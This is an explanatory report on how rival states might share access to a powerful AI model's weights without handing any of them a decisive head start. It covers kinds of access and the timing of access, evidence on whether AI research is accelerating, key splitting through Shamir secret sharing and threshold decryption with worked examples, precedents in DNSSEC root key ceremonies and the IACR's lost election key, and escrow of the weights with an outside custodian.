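# Sharing access to powerful AI among rivals without giving anyone a decisive head start

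## What the parties want, and what a head start is worth

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. Most people who use AI have only query access, which means they send questions over a network to the company that holds the weights and receive answers. This works well enough for a business and its customers, but it works badly for governments or companies that distrust one another, because each may want the same very powerful model and may fear what another could do by having it first.

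Cryptographers, hardware engineers and scholars of international politics have proposed a range of arrangements for such cases. Under the technical proposals, the parties might split the key to the encrypted weights, leave the weights with a custodian, or run the model on chips that hide their contents from their owner. Other proposals concern timing. The parties could release the model to everyone at once, for example, or sign a treaty that sets when each of them acts. Much of this work is at an early stage. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list shared governance of models and the prevention of model theft as unsolved problems, and they warn that broad access to a system can conflict with keeping it secure.

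### Three states and one model

Suppose three states, A, B and C, distrust one another but have each paid a third of the cost of training a new model. They trained it in a data centre on A's territory, because A had the chips and the electricity, and the only complete copy of the weights is there. B has large data centres of its own, while C has few and would have to rent capacity. The model is good at designing drugs, finding flaws in software and doing AI research.

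All three want to use the AI. B and C fear that A, as host, will use it months before they can, or will keep the best version for itself. A fears that once B has the weights, nobody can stop B from doing as it likes with them. C has reason to fear both A and B, because it has the fewest computers and so the least to fall back on.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder version of this situation, in which partners pool data, computers or researchers to build a model and then want a joint say in what happens to it. These partners mainly worry about dividing the profits. States would worry about profits too, but they can recover from losing their share of the revenue, and perhaps not from a rival's decisive head start.

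### What "access" can mean

A could give B and C a copy of the model's weights, a share of control over the weights, the right to send queries, or only the benefits the model produces. People call all of these "access", and if the negotiators don't define the term, their talks will go wrong early.

A copy of the model gives B more than any other form of access. With the weights in its own data centre, B can run the model without asking anyone, retrain it for new purposes and study how it works. Handing over a copy is also irreversible. Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem. Whoever receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit stops them from passing it on. Even if B returns the file, A cannot tell whether B kept another copy, because duplicating a file leaves no mark on the original. Some licences for openly published models let the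 developer sue over misuse, but Bluemke and colleagues point out that this does not prevent the misuse, and that the developer may never hear of it. If A and B are sovereign states, it is doubtful that A could sue at all.

A copy also gives the recipient more than it asked for. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate what they call the bundling problem with a driving licence, which also reveals a person's height and eye colour when they show it to prove their age. If C wants the model only for drug design, the copy it receives can also find flaws in software.

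Query access avoids both problems for A. The weights stay where they are, and A can set rules on their use. A can also cut B off the same day if B breaks the rules or the model turns out to have an unexpected ability. But B keeps every answer it has already received, including any software flaws the model found and any research ideas it suggested.

To B, the same feature looks like a threat, because A can cut B off for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. A also sees every question B asks, unless the parties add further protections. And B cannot easily tell whether the answers come from the model it paid for. Bluemke and colleagues call this the edit problem, in which a recipient cannot know whether the holder altered a piece of information before sending it. In the three-state case, A could give B a weaker version of the model and keep the full one for itself.

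Bluemke and colleagues compare a share of control to a safety-deposit box that opens only with several keys. If the weights cannot run without C's consent, C has a veto, which is worth a good deal to a small state. But a veto can only stop a use, so if A switched off the data centre, C could not use its veto to get the model running again.

C might also settle for the benefits alone, such as the medicines or a fixed share of the revenue. Reuel and colleagues treat fair distribution of benefits as one purpose of access, but C can receive benefits without having access. C then grows richer, while A still chooses what the model works on and keeps any military or research advantage that comes with it.

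The three states could instead give the weights to an outsider they all trust. But the outsider would then know and control more than any of them, so somebody would have to watch the outsider.

### Three ways of going first

Access can differ in timing as well as in kind. Under simultaneous access, A, B and C receive the model at the same time. Under staged access, chosen groups use it one after another before general release. Companies commonly stage access. At the end of September 2026, for example, Google was offering its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected users, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a write-up by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Any staging gives somebody a head start, a period in which one party can use a capability and the others cannot.

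The simplest way for A to go first is to use the model earlier. Suppose A uses it for ninety days and then lets B and C query it. A's head start ends there, but the effects of what A did in that time may last. If the model found flaws in software that all three states run, A has had three months to repair its own systems without telling B and C about the flaws in theirs.

A party can also gain a head start by copying the model. If A makes a second copy outside the agreed arrangement, no schedule limits its head start, because A can use the model without the arrangement. B and C may never learn that the copy exists.

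A can also use the shared model for AI research and train a better one, so that by the time B and C get access, they receive A's second-best model. B could do the same with a copy of the model, but C could hardly do so because it has too few computers. Equal access to the first model does not solve this problem. A could promise not to train a successor, but it may later be strong enough to break that promise without consequence, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

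### How a lead of months could become a lasting one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other respects that would let its holder dominate the world. B and C have reason to worry well before A reaches that point. For them, A's lead is decisive once they can no longer catch up or resist, regardless of what A then does with it.

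Bostrom judged whether a lead is decisive by comparing the gap between the leading project and the next one with the time the leader needs to get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a small gap is enough, because the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will do it side by side. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. So whether a three-month lead is decisive depends on how long that advance takes.

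The main reason to expect AI capabilities to rise quickly is that AI can do AI research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without additional chips. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can itself take months. But the paper argues that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so further improvements could ease these limits.

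A head start is worth more if each doubling of capability comes faster than the last. Suppose A's capability doubles every six months and B follows the same path six months later. A is then twice as capable as B, and will still be twice as capable in five years. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. After eleven and a quarter months, A has doubled four times and is at sixteen times its starting level, while B, which started six months later, has not finished its first doubling. No real process could keep to that schedule, which would make A's capability infinite by month twelve, but it would not have to last long to put B out of the race.

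Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If growth feeds on itself and keeps speeding up, a country that starts slightly ahead can come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone, even while its rivals' economies keep growing.

### Why a lead might fade

The record of earlier technologies is evidence against this. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Four years of monopoly did not make the American lead permanent, partly because the country had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders did not try to use them to preserve it. Someone who accepts the compounding argument can fairly reply that bombs do not design better bombs, but that reply depends on whether AI research really does compound.

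AI also seems easier to imitate than bombs were. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Unlike a data centre, an algorithm can leave a company in one employee's head. If most of A's lead consists of ideas, B can close much of it by hiring, by reading, or by working out from a published model how its makers built it.

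Physical limits slow the leader as well. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a laboratory has ten times as much labour, including work by AI, but no more computers, the formula gives about 3.5 times the progress. The idea is that researchers end up waiting for computers.

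This only partly helps B. Suppose all three states have the same model and equally able researchers, but A has four times as many research computers as B. By the formula, A's software still improves almost twice as fast. Because AI researchers run on computers, A could also have more of them, which would make the difference larger. Equal access to a model leads to equal progress only if the parties are equal in other ways. The physical bottleneck slows everyone, but it slows C the most.

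### What the companies' own research pace suggests

Until 2026 this argument ran mostly on theory. There are now some measurements, and they do not all point the same way.

The strongest evidence for compounding is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as they had before, measured on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The margin of error is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. If only A's progress doubled in speed, a six-month head start would contain a year of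 progress at the old rate.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses that doubling to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on algorithms and on the size of training runs. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, and Cotra considers two to three times a reasonable range. Progress in algorithms depends in turn on labour and on computers for experiments. If those two matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to algorithms, or four to nine times. Keeping up the faster pace takes still more, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, though she is very uncertain, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.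 If AI keeps accelerating its own development, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

That chain rests on a measurement that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to buy them more computers, and that AI's share falls below half when those computers are counted. The cause matters to B and C because a speed-up that comes mostly from AI goes to whoever can use the model, whereas one that comes largely from computers stays with whoever owns them, though rivals can at least count data centres.

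One good model is weak evidence of a lasting change in the pace of progress. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the leap Anthropic made with its Mythos model. If so, later models would fall back towards the trend. The post's guess was that the run took about 10^27 operations. Kaplan has since written that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26, and that public estimates have usually been too high. He did not settle the figure for Mythos, but his remarks make large training runs a less likely explanation for the general trend.

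By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports this remark and adds that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to the same article, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

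The October finding and the November remark can both be true. AI may write most of the code while the time between generations hardly changes, because writing code was never the slowest step. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two. The interview included no measurement that would settle which explanation is right, and executives like to describe their products as improving quickly. The October report is better evidence, but it covers only one company up to early autumn, so it does not rule out that Anthropic has accelerated or that Google will.

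If computers for experiments are the tightest limit, then choosing better experiments is the most valuable thing AI could learn to do. Suppose an AI chose them so well that a laboratory learned twice as much from each hour of computing. If we treat that gain as a doubling of computers, software progress would speed up by around 37% under Greenblatt's formula. Scarce computers would then hold the leader back less than we would expect from its number of chips.

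Sceptics can point to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of their internal AI use. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so anyone who infers A's head start from test scores will probably overrate it. Short tasks could still add up to a large speed-up if people hand over thousands of them a day. Experts disagree about all this. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated AI research and describes both the expectation of rapid acceleration and the view that these tools are a mundane extension of earlier ones.

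### How quickly rivals have caught up

A second kind of evidence is whether followers close the gap, regardless of why leaders speed up. Google is one example. In July 2026, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* quoted staff who felt one step behind their competitors. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of returning to the top "have dropped to zero". On 30 September, Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 on its index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was 23 points above Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier.

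The lead closed within weeks of informed observers saying it was permanent. This is evidence against the idea that leads in AI already grow until rivals can't catch up. However, the follower was one of the richest companies in the world and planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year, so the case is some evidence about B's prospects but very little about C's.

Chinese developers are closer to the position of a state that has to catch up from outside. Many of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind the strongest public models. One would expect a roughly steady lag like this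 if ideas spread steadily and both sides move at similar speeds. If the leader's advantage were compounding rapidly, the lag would be growing.

But the comparison covers only released models, and the leading American companies hold stronger ones that they have not released. If a lead began to compound, it would do so inside the company first, and the gap between released models might be the last place it appeared. Followers also learn a good deal from what leaders publish and sell, so a leader that kept its best model to itself would slow them down. The lags of the past few years come from a period when leaders mostly sold what they made. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that competitors can learn from what it discloses.

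B and C would therefore find it hard to know how far ahead A was, and A might be slow to notice too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, at which AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

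Some shared measures of AI progress are beginning to appear. OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A state could therefore match its rivals on loss and still be well ahead of them in what its models can do in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies also report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their computing power. If A built a successor in private, those figures would change first, and B and C would have to get them from A.

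## Splitting the key to encrypted weights

B and C may never know exactly what A does with the weights in its data centre, but they could try to prevent A from reading them without their cooperation. The three states would encrypt the weights, split the decryption key into shares and take one each. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979, and institutions already use similar arrangements to protect votes and a key that much of the internet depends on.

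*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, every possible group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's arithmetic alternative, called secret sharing, sets a k-of-n threshold, meaning that any k of n holders can recover a secret, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

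### A small example

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and A, B and C want any two of them to be able to recover it. Two points determine a straight line and one point does not, so a dealer draws a line whose value at zero is the secret and whose slope is random. If the slope comes out as 3, the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The dealer gives A the line's value at 1, which is 10. B gets the value at 2, which is 13 and reduces to 2. C gets the value at 3, which is 16 and reduces to 5.

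When A and B compare shares, they see the value change by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step along the line. This equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and one step back from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C also find a slope of 3, because 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from B's share give 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. A and C see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also find a slope of 3 and get 7 by going one step back from A's share.

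A alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the secret were 4, the slope would be 6. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and because the dealer chose the slope at random, A has no reason to prefer any of those secrets. Neither a faster computer nor a smarter AI would help A, because a single share contains no information about the secret.

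Higher thresholds need curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a 6-of-9 arrangement uses a polynomial of degree five. Real systems also replace 11 with a very large prime, because anyone with the encrypted file could try all eleven possible keys.

### From a short key to a very large file

A share in Shamir's scheme is about as long as the secret. If the states split the weights directly, each would have to store a share the size of the whole model, which can run to a terabyte or more. It is much easier to encrypt the weights once, let every state keep a full copy of the encrypted file, and split only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. No state can then withhold the file from the others or decrypt it alone.

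Shamir intended secret sharing for protecting encryption keys, since encrypting a key only creates another key to protect. If the owner keeps the key in one safe, a single fire can destroy it, and copies in several safes give a thief more chances to steal it. If the key is split into five shares and any three can recover it, the owner can lose any two in a fire and still recover the key, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. Shamir also recommended the method for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and noted that requiring every member's consent lets any one of them paralyse the group with a veto.

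In one of Shamir's own examples, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The key is vulnerable while the machine works, because all of it exists in one place, and the executives have to trust that the machine deletes it afterwards. The dealer is also a weak point, since whoever drew the line knew the secret from the beginning. A dishonest dealer could also hand out shares that do not fit together, although later schemes, called verifiable secret sharing, let the holders check for this.

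### Decrypting without assembling the key

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted message and passes on only the result. In the example, the secret equals twice A's share minus B's, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Now suppose the secret is an exponent, as it is in ElGamal encryption, the usual method for encrypting ballots in verifiable electronic elections. To decrypt a message, someone has to raise a certain number c from that message to the power 7. A can send c^10 and B can send c^2, and anyone can combine them:

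(c^10)^2 ÷ c^2 = c^18 = c^7

The last step works because ElGamal uses numbers whose powers repeat in a fixed cycle, here of length 11. A and B have decrypted the message without either showing its share to anyone, and no computer ever held the 7.

The holders can also do without a dealer. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) describes the simplest way, which several voting systems use. Each trustee picks a private number and publishes a value derived from it, and anyone can multiply these values to get the public key that encrypts the ballots. The matching decryption key is the sum of the private numbers, and nobody ever computes that sum.

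Protocols of this kind are easy to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published election scheme fails when most of the trustees are dishonest, even though it came with a proof that it was secure for any threshold. One trustee can end up knowing the whole key while an honest trustee's checks all succeed. Specialists had long known about such attacks, but the proof overlooked them. The voting system Belenios cites the flawed scheme but uses a variant that Benaloh and colleagues proved secure. If A exploited a mistake like this, B and C would wrongly believe they held a veto.

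Threshold decryption also doesn't protect data after it is decrypted. This hardly matters in an election, because the output is a tally that everyone is supposed to see. But if the output is a model's weights, or the short key to the file that contains them, whoever receives it has a copy of the model.

### Nine founding members, six shares

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) applies the idea to a proposed joint project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and "if technically feasible" nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds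 of those members agreed. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method".

The provision is meant to restrain the United States, which would host half of the project's data centres. Forethought worries that the American government might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

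Two thirds of nine is six, so any six members could open the weights and any four could prevent it by refusing. If four members lost their shares, the other five could never open the weights. The United States would need five partners, and its Five Eyes intelligence allies, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would supply four.

Equal shares would not match the project's voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and releasing the weights would require two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founding members, so under the rules no release could happen without American consent. But if each founding member holds one share, six of the other eight could decrypt the weights against American wishes. That would break the treaty, but the encryption would not prevent it. Unequal shares are possible in principle. Shamir gave the example of a company president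 who holds three shares and can sign alone, while ordinary executives need two colleagues. But giving the United States enough shares to decrypt the weights alone would defeat the purpose of the provision.

It is unclear whether the United States would agree to any of this. The same plan would give the leaders of all nine countries access to kill switches for the data centres, and Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". Forethought presents the note as a work in progress, and the draft treaty appended to it has no clause on encrypting the weights. Nobody has tried the arrangement with a frontier model, so the best evidence on how it would work comes from people who already manage shared keys.

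### The internet's root key

When a computer looks up a web address, digital signatures let it check that nobody has tampered with the answer. These signatures trace back to a single root key, which a group of people meets at regular ceremonies to use. The *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), sets out who has to take part. Three of the seven volunteers called crypto officers must attend before anyone can activate the device that holds the key. Restoring the backup takes five of seven other volunteers, who each keep a smart card. Further staff have to open the room and the safes, so reaching the key takes at least seven people in four roles.

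The device is also never connected to a network, and it can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers.

IANA also tries to make sure that the cards survive. Under its *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the people who keep the backup cards must prove every year that they still have them, and about every five years they travel to a ceremony to have the cards tested or updated. They must also be ready to attend an emergency ceremony at two or three days' notice. When they retire, they hand over to a successor in person. Even so, only four crypto officers, one more than the minimum, took part in the 57th ceremony in April 2025, according to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*.

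IANA's arrangement is an encouraging precedent for splitting a key among countries. *Trusted Community Representatives* lists backup-card holders from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States, so no government could assemble five cards from its own citizens. IANA also bars people directly affiliated with the organisations that run the system.

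The arrangement still depends heavily on its host. Both sites are in the United States, and the volunteers need an American visa if their nationality requires one. The crypto officers hold keys to deposit boxes inside the operator's building, which contain the cards that activate the device, but they do not hold pieces of the root key itself. A 2008 diagram on an American government website, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, showed several separate operators who would each have held a fragment of the root key, but today there is only one operator. If A, B and C copied the present system on A's territory, A could refuse entry to the officials from B and C.

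The root key also differs from a model in what its guardians approve. At a ceremony they let the device sign a particular set of records while the key stays inside, which resembles giving query access to a model. A vote to decrypt weights is more like a vote to take the key out of the device and give it to someone.

### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the leading academic conferences in cryptography, could not decrypt the result of its own election. Its members voted between 17 October and 16 November for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each vote, and three trustees each held part of the key. Decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could read the votes without the third.

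Two trustees uploaded their parts of the key, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. Nobody could recover the tally, so the association had to cancel the election. In an announcement that Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung is a distinguished cryptographer who in 1991 proposed, with Rafail Ostrovsky, a way of renewing secret shares, so the loss is hard to blame on ignorance.

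The association restarted the vote, to run from 21 November to 20 December, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written procedures for the trustees. heise online's *WTF* correctly described the new threshold as a slight weakening of security, because any two trustees can now do what previously took all three.

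Benaloh and colleagues had pointed out this fragility the year before. The Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) explains that Helios did not support a 2-of-3 threshold. Three trustees can work around this by sitting round a table and each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

Copies can also undo a threshold without anyone noticing. When a trustee loses a key, Benaloh and colleagues observe, people tend to blame the organiser, so the organiser has a strong incentive to obtain copies of all the keys, even with no wish to read anybody's vote. In Franklin County, Idaho, local citizens acted as trustees for an encrypted count in 2022. They used devices and software that others had given them. The election administrator then kept the devices in safes, together with thumb drives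 that held copies of the keys. On paper several people had to cooperate, but in practice the administrator had everything in one place. (Only 113 people cast a ballot, and the links between votes and voters were weak, so little was at stake.)

States would send better-trained people than a county can, but they would still have to ask who wrote the software that handles the shares, since a program can show the right messages while leaking the secret. Swiss Post runs its four key-holding components on four different operating systems to limit the damage from a flaw in any one, but all four components appear to be under Swiss Post's own authority. If A had authority over all four systems, B and C would be little better protected than with a single system.

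### How many shares should it take?

The association's mistake and IANA's precautions both concern how high to set the threshold. A higher threshold protects better against conspiracies but makes accidents more dangerous. IANA designed its rules so that, if 5% of the people involved are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to misuse the root key is below one in a million. The crypto officers' threshold of three out of seven would not achieve this alone, because at that rate the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.4%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the other roles.

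The same arithmetic roughly illustrates the choice nine countries would face if each had a 5% chance of wrongly giving up its share and, separately, a 5% chance of losing it.

| Shares needed, out of nine | Chance that enough members give up their shares | Chance that too few shares survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 39 million |
| 5 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
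| 9 | 1 in 510 billion | 1 in 2.7 |

Forethought's threshold of six looks sensible here. It makes misuse harder, at a higher risk of locking everyone out. Requiring all nine shares would be reckless unless the members kept backups, and each backup would add to the risk of theft.

The calculation is weak because it treats the holders as independent. That is reasonable for a Czech engineer and a New Zealand engineer who volunteer for IANA, but allies share intelligence, depend on one another for defence and respond to the same crises. If the Five Eyes countries always act together, and the chance that they decide to break the agreement is still 5%, they need just one more share from the other four members. The chance of a wrongful opening then rises from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 110. The 5% is invented in both cases, but the increase comes from the alliance, and adding more members of the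 same alliance would not reverse it.

Coercion has a similar effect. A government can order its own officials to hand over a share, and a strong state can threaten a weaker one. Six governments could also pool their shares in private without leaving a trace for the other three to find, because each member already has the encrypted file and recovering a key from shares takes only a computer. The root key's guardians would find this harder because they must get past logs, cameras and locks that other people control.

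Renewing the shares helps against theft. Shamir noted that the holders can switch to a new curve with the same secret, after which old shares do not combine with new ones. A spy who steals one share a year then never collects enough that work together. But the old shares still combine with each other, so six governments that keep theirs instead of destroying them can open the old file whenever they like, even if some have left the project.

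Members could also block access to the weights for their own advantage. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the four founding members that Forethought chose for their place in the chip supply chain, could together keep the weights locked until they got something they wanted. That power may be part of what they would be paying for. A state that was close to finishing a rival model would have a different reason to block, because every month of deadlock would help it catch up. Under a rule that needs every share, such a state could destroy its own share and claim it was an accident, and the others could not prove otherwise.

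### Copies before and after the lock

Even a perfect threshold scheme controls only the encrypted copy. Ordinary training computers have to read the weights to adjust them, so somebody has access to the model before it is encrypted. In the three-state case that is A. In Forethought's plan it would be a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, along with whoever controls the data centre. If anyone with access keeps a readable copy, they can use it without the key shares held by everyone else. B and C also cannot tell from an encrypted file whether it contains the best version of the model or an earlier one.

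The same problem returns when the parties want to use the model. Ordinary computers can run it only if its weights are decrypted, so once six members have agreed to decrypt, whoever operates the machine can copy the weights. Chips that hide their memory from the owner and methods of computing on weights that stay split are both meant to prevent this. Without such protection, the key holders can decide whether to decrypt the model but can't control what people do with it afterward.

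A split key is therefore most useful for a model that nobody is running. Three states could store a finished model this way while they negotiate the terms of its use or wait for safety tests, if they trust whoever trained it to have deleted every other copy. A thief who broke into one state's archive would get an unreadable file and one useless share. However, the protection would last only until someone broke the encryption. A single share will never reveal the key, but the encryption of the file and of its key relies on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard. If someone solved them, each state would already have a copy to decrypt.

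The organisations that guard keys today can also recover from failure in ways that the holders of a model cannot. If someone steals or loses the root key, IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* provides for a replacement. The operators also change the key in normal times, and Wessels and Arends report in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the latest change, due to finish in October 2026, went smoothly. The cryptographers could ask their members to vote again. But once someone has copied a model's weights, a new key protects only the copies that were already encrypted.

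If the holders lose too many shares, the parties can retrain the model, but the delay would hurt C most. C would have paid for a file nobody can read and would have to ask A or B to redo the training.

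## Depositing the weights with an outside custodian

Under an escrow arrangement, the three states would leave a readable copy of the weights with an outsider, who would release it only under conditions that A, B and C had agreed in advance. C could then no longer lose the model because somebody mislaid a share of a key. Escrow would help B and C mainly if A cut off their access. It would do much less to reduce A's head start, because A would normally keep using its own copy.

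### How software escrow works

Businesses have used escrow for software since the 1980s, according to *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024). Suppose a bank runs its payments on a program from a small developer. Only the developer has the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to repair the program, so the bank could be left with a program it can't repair if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer won't give the bank a copy because the code is its most valuable secret. Instead, it deposits a copy with an escrow agent, a company that stores the code and releases it to the bank only if the developer fails in a way they agreed on beforehand.

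Escrow London's publicly available *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) sets out typical terms. The developer has 20 business days to deliver a complete copy, with the passwords and instructions for rebuilding the program, and must send another copy after each new release. Escrow agents offer several levels of checking. According to Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), the simplest confirms only that the files open and contain no viruses, while a full check rebuilds the program from scratch to prove that it works. Escrow London gives the developer 30 days to replace an incomplete deposit, but does not guarantee that one that passes the check is complete.

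The bank can ask for the code if the developer goes bankrupt, stops trading or leaves a serious support failure unrepaired for ten business days after a complaint. It can also ask if the developer sells the program to a new owner who won't offer similar protection. An officer of the bank has to make a formal declaration about what happened, and the developer then has ten business days to object. Without an objection, the agent releases the code within ten more business days. If the developer objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides give it joint instructions or a single arbitrator decides. The arbitrator decides only whether a release event had occurred, using documents and without a hearing.

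An undisputed release can therefore take about four weeks. In a dispute, the time limits for objecting, requesting arbitration and filing papers add up to about six weeks, and the template sets no deadline for the decision. A bank can probably tolerate the delay as long as its program keeps running. For B and C, every week of procedure would lengthen A's head start, and A could object to each request just to gain time.

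Bankruptcy is also a good trigger because anyone can look it up. B and C would notice if A cut them off, but might not notice if A broke a promise and trained a successor in secret. And while a court can force a software company to accept an arbitrator's decision, it would struggle to do the same to A.

### What changes when the deposit is a model

Unlike an old payroll program, which still pays salaries, an old AI model loses much of its value once rivals have better ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. At that pace, if A deposited one of the best closed models and never updated it, after seven months B and C would have little more for cyber work than anyone could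 download. The usual duty to update the deposit would not solve this, because it applies only to new releases of the same product, and A could keep the successor for internal use or call it a different product.

The deposit is also useless without computers to run the model. Escode's list of what belongs in an AI deposit includes a description of the necessary chips, but C would still have to get the chips themselves from someone else, probably A or B.

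The custodian would be the first outsider able to use the model. A custodian of payroll software has little reason to run it, but a custodian of A's model could use it to search for flaws in other people's software before B or C had access. The states might insist on a custodian with no large computers, but it could not check the deposit properly, because it would have to run the weights to learn whether they are those of the model A promised. Any custodian able to do this check could also use the model for itself.

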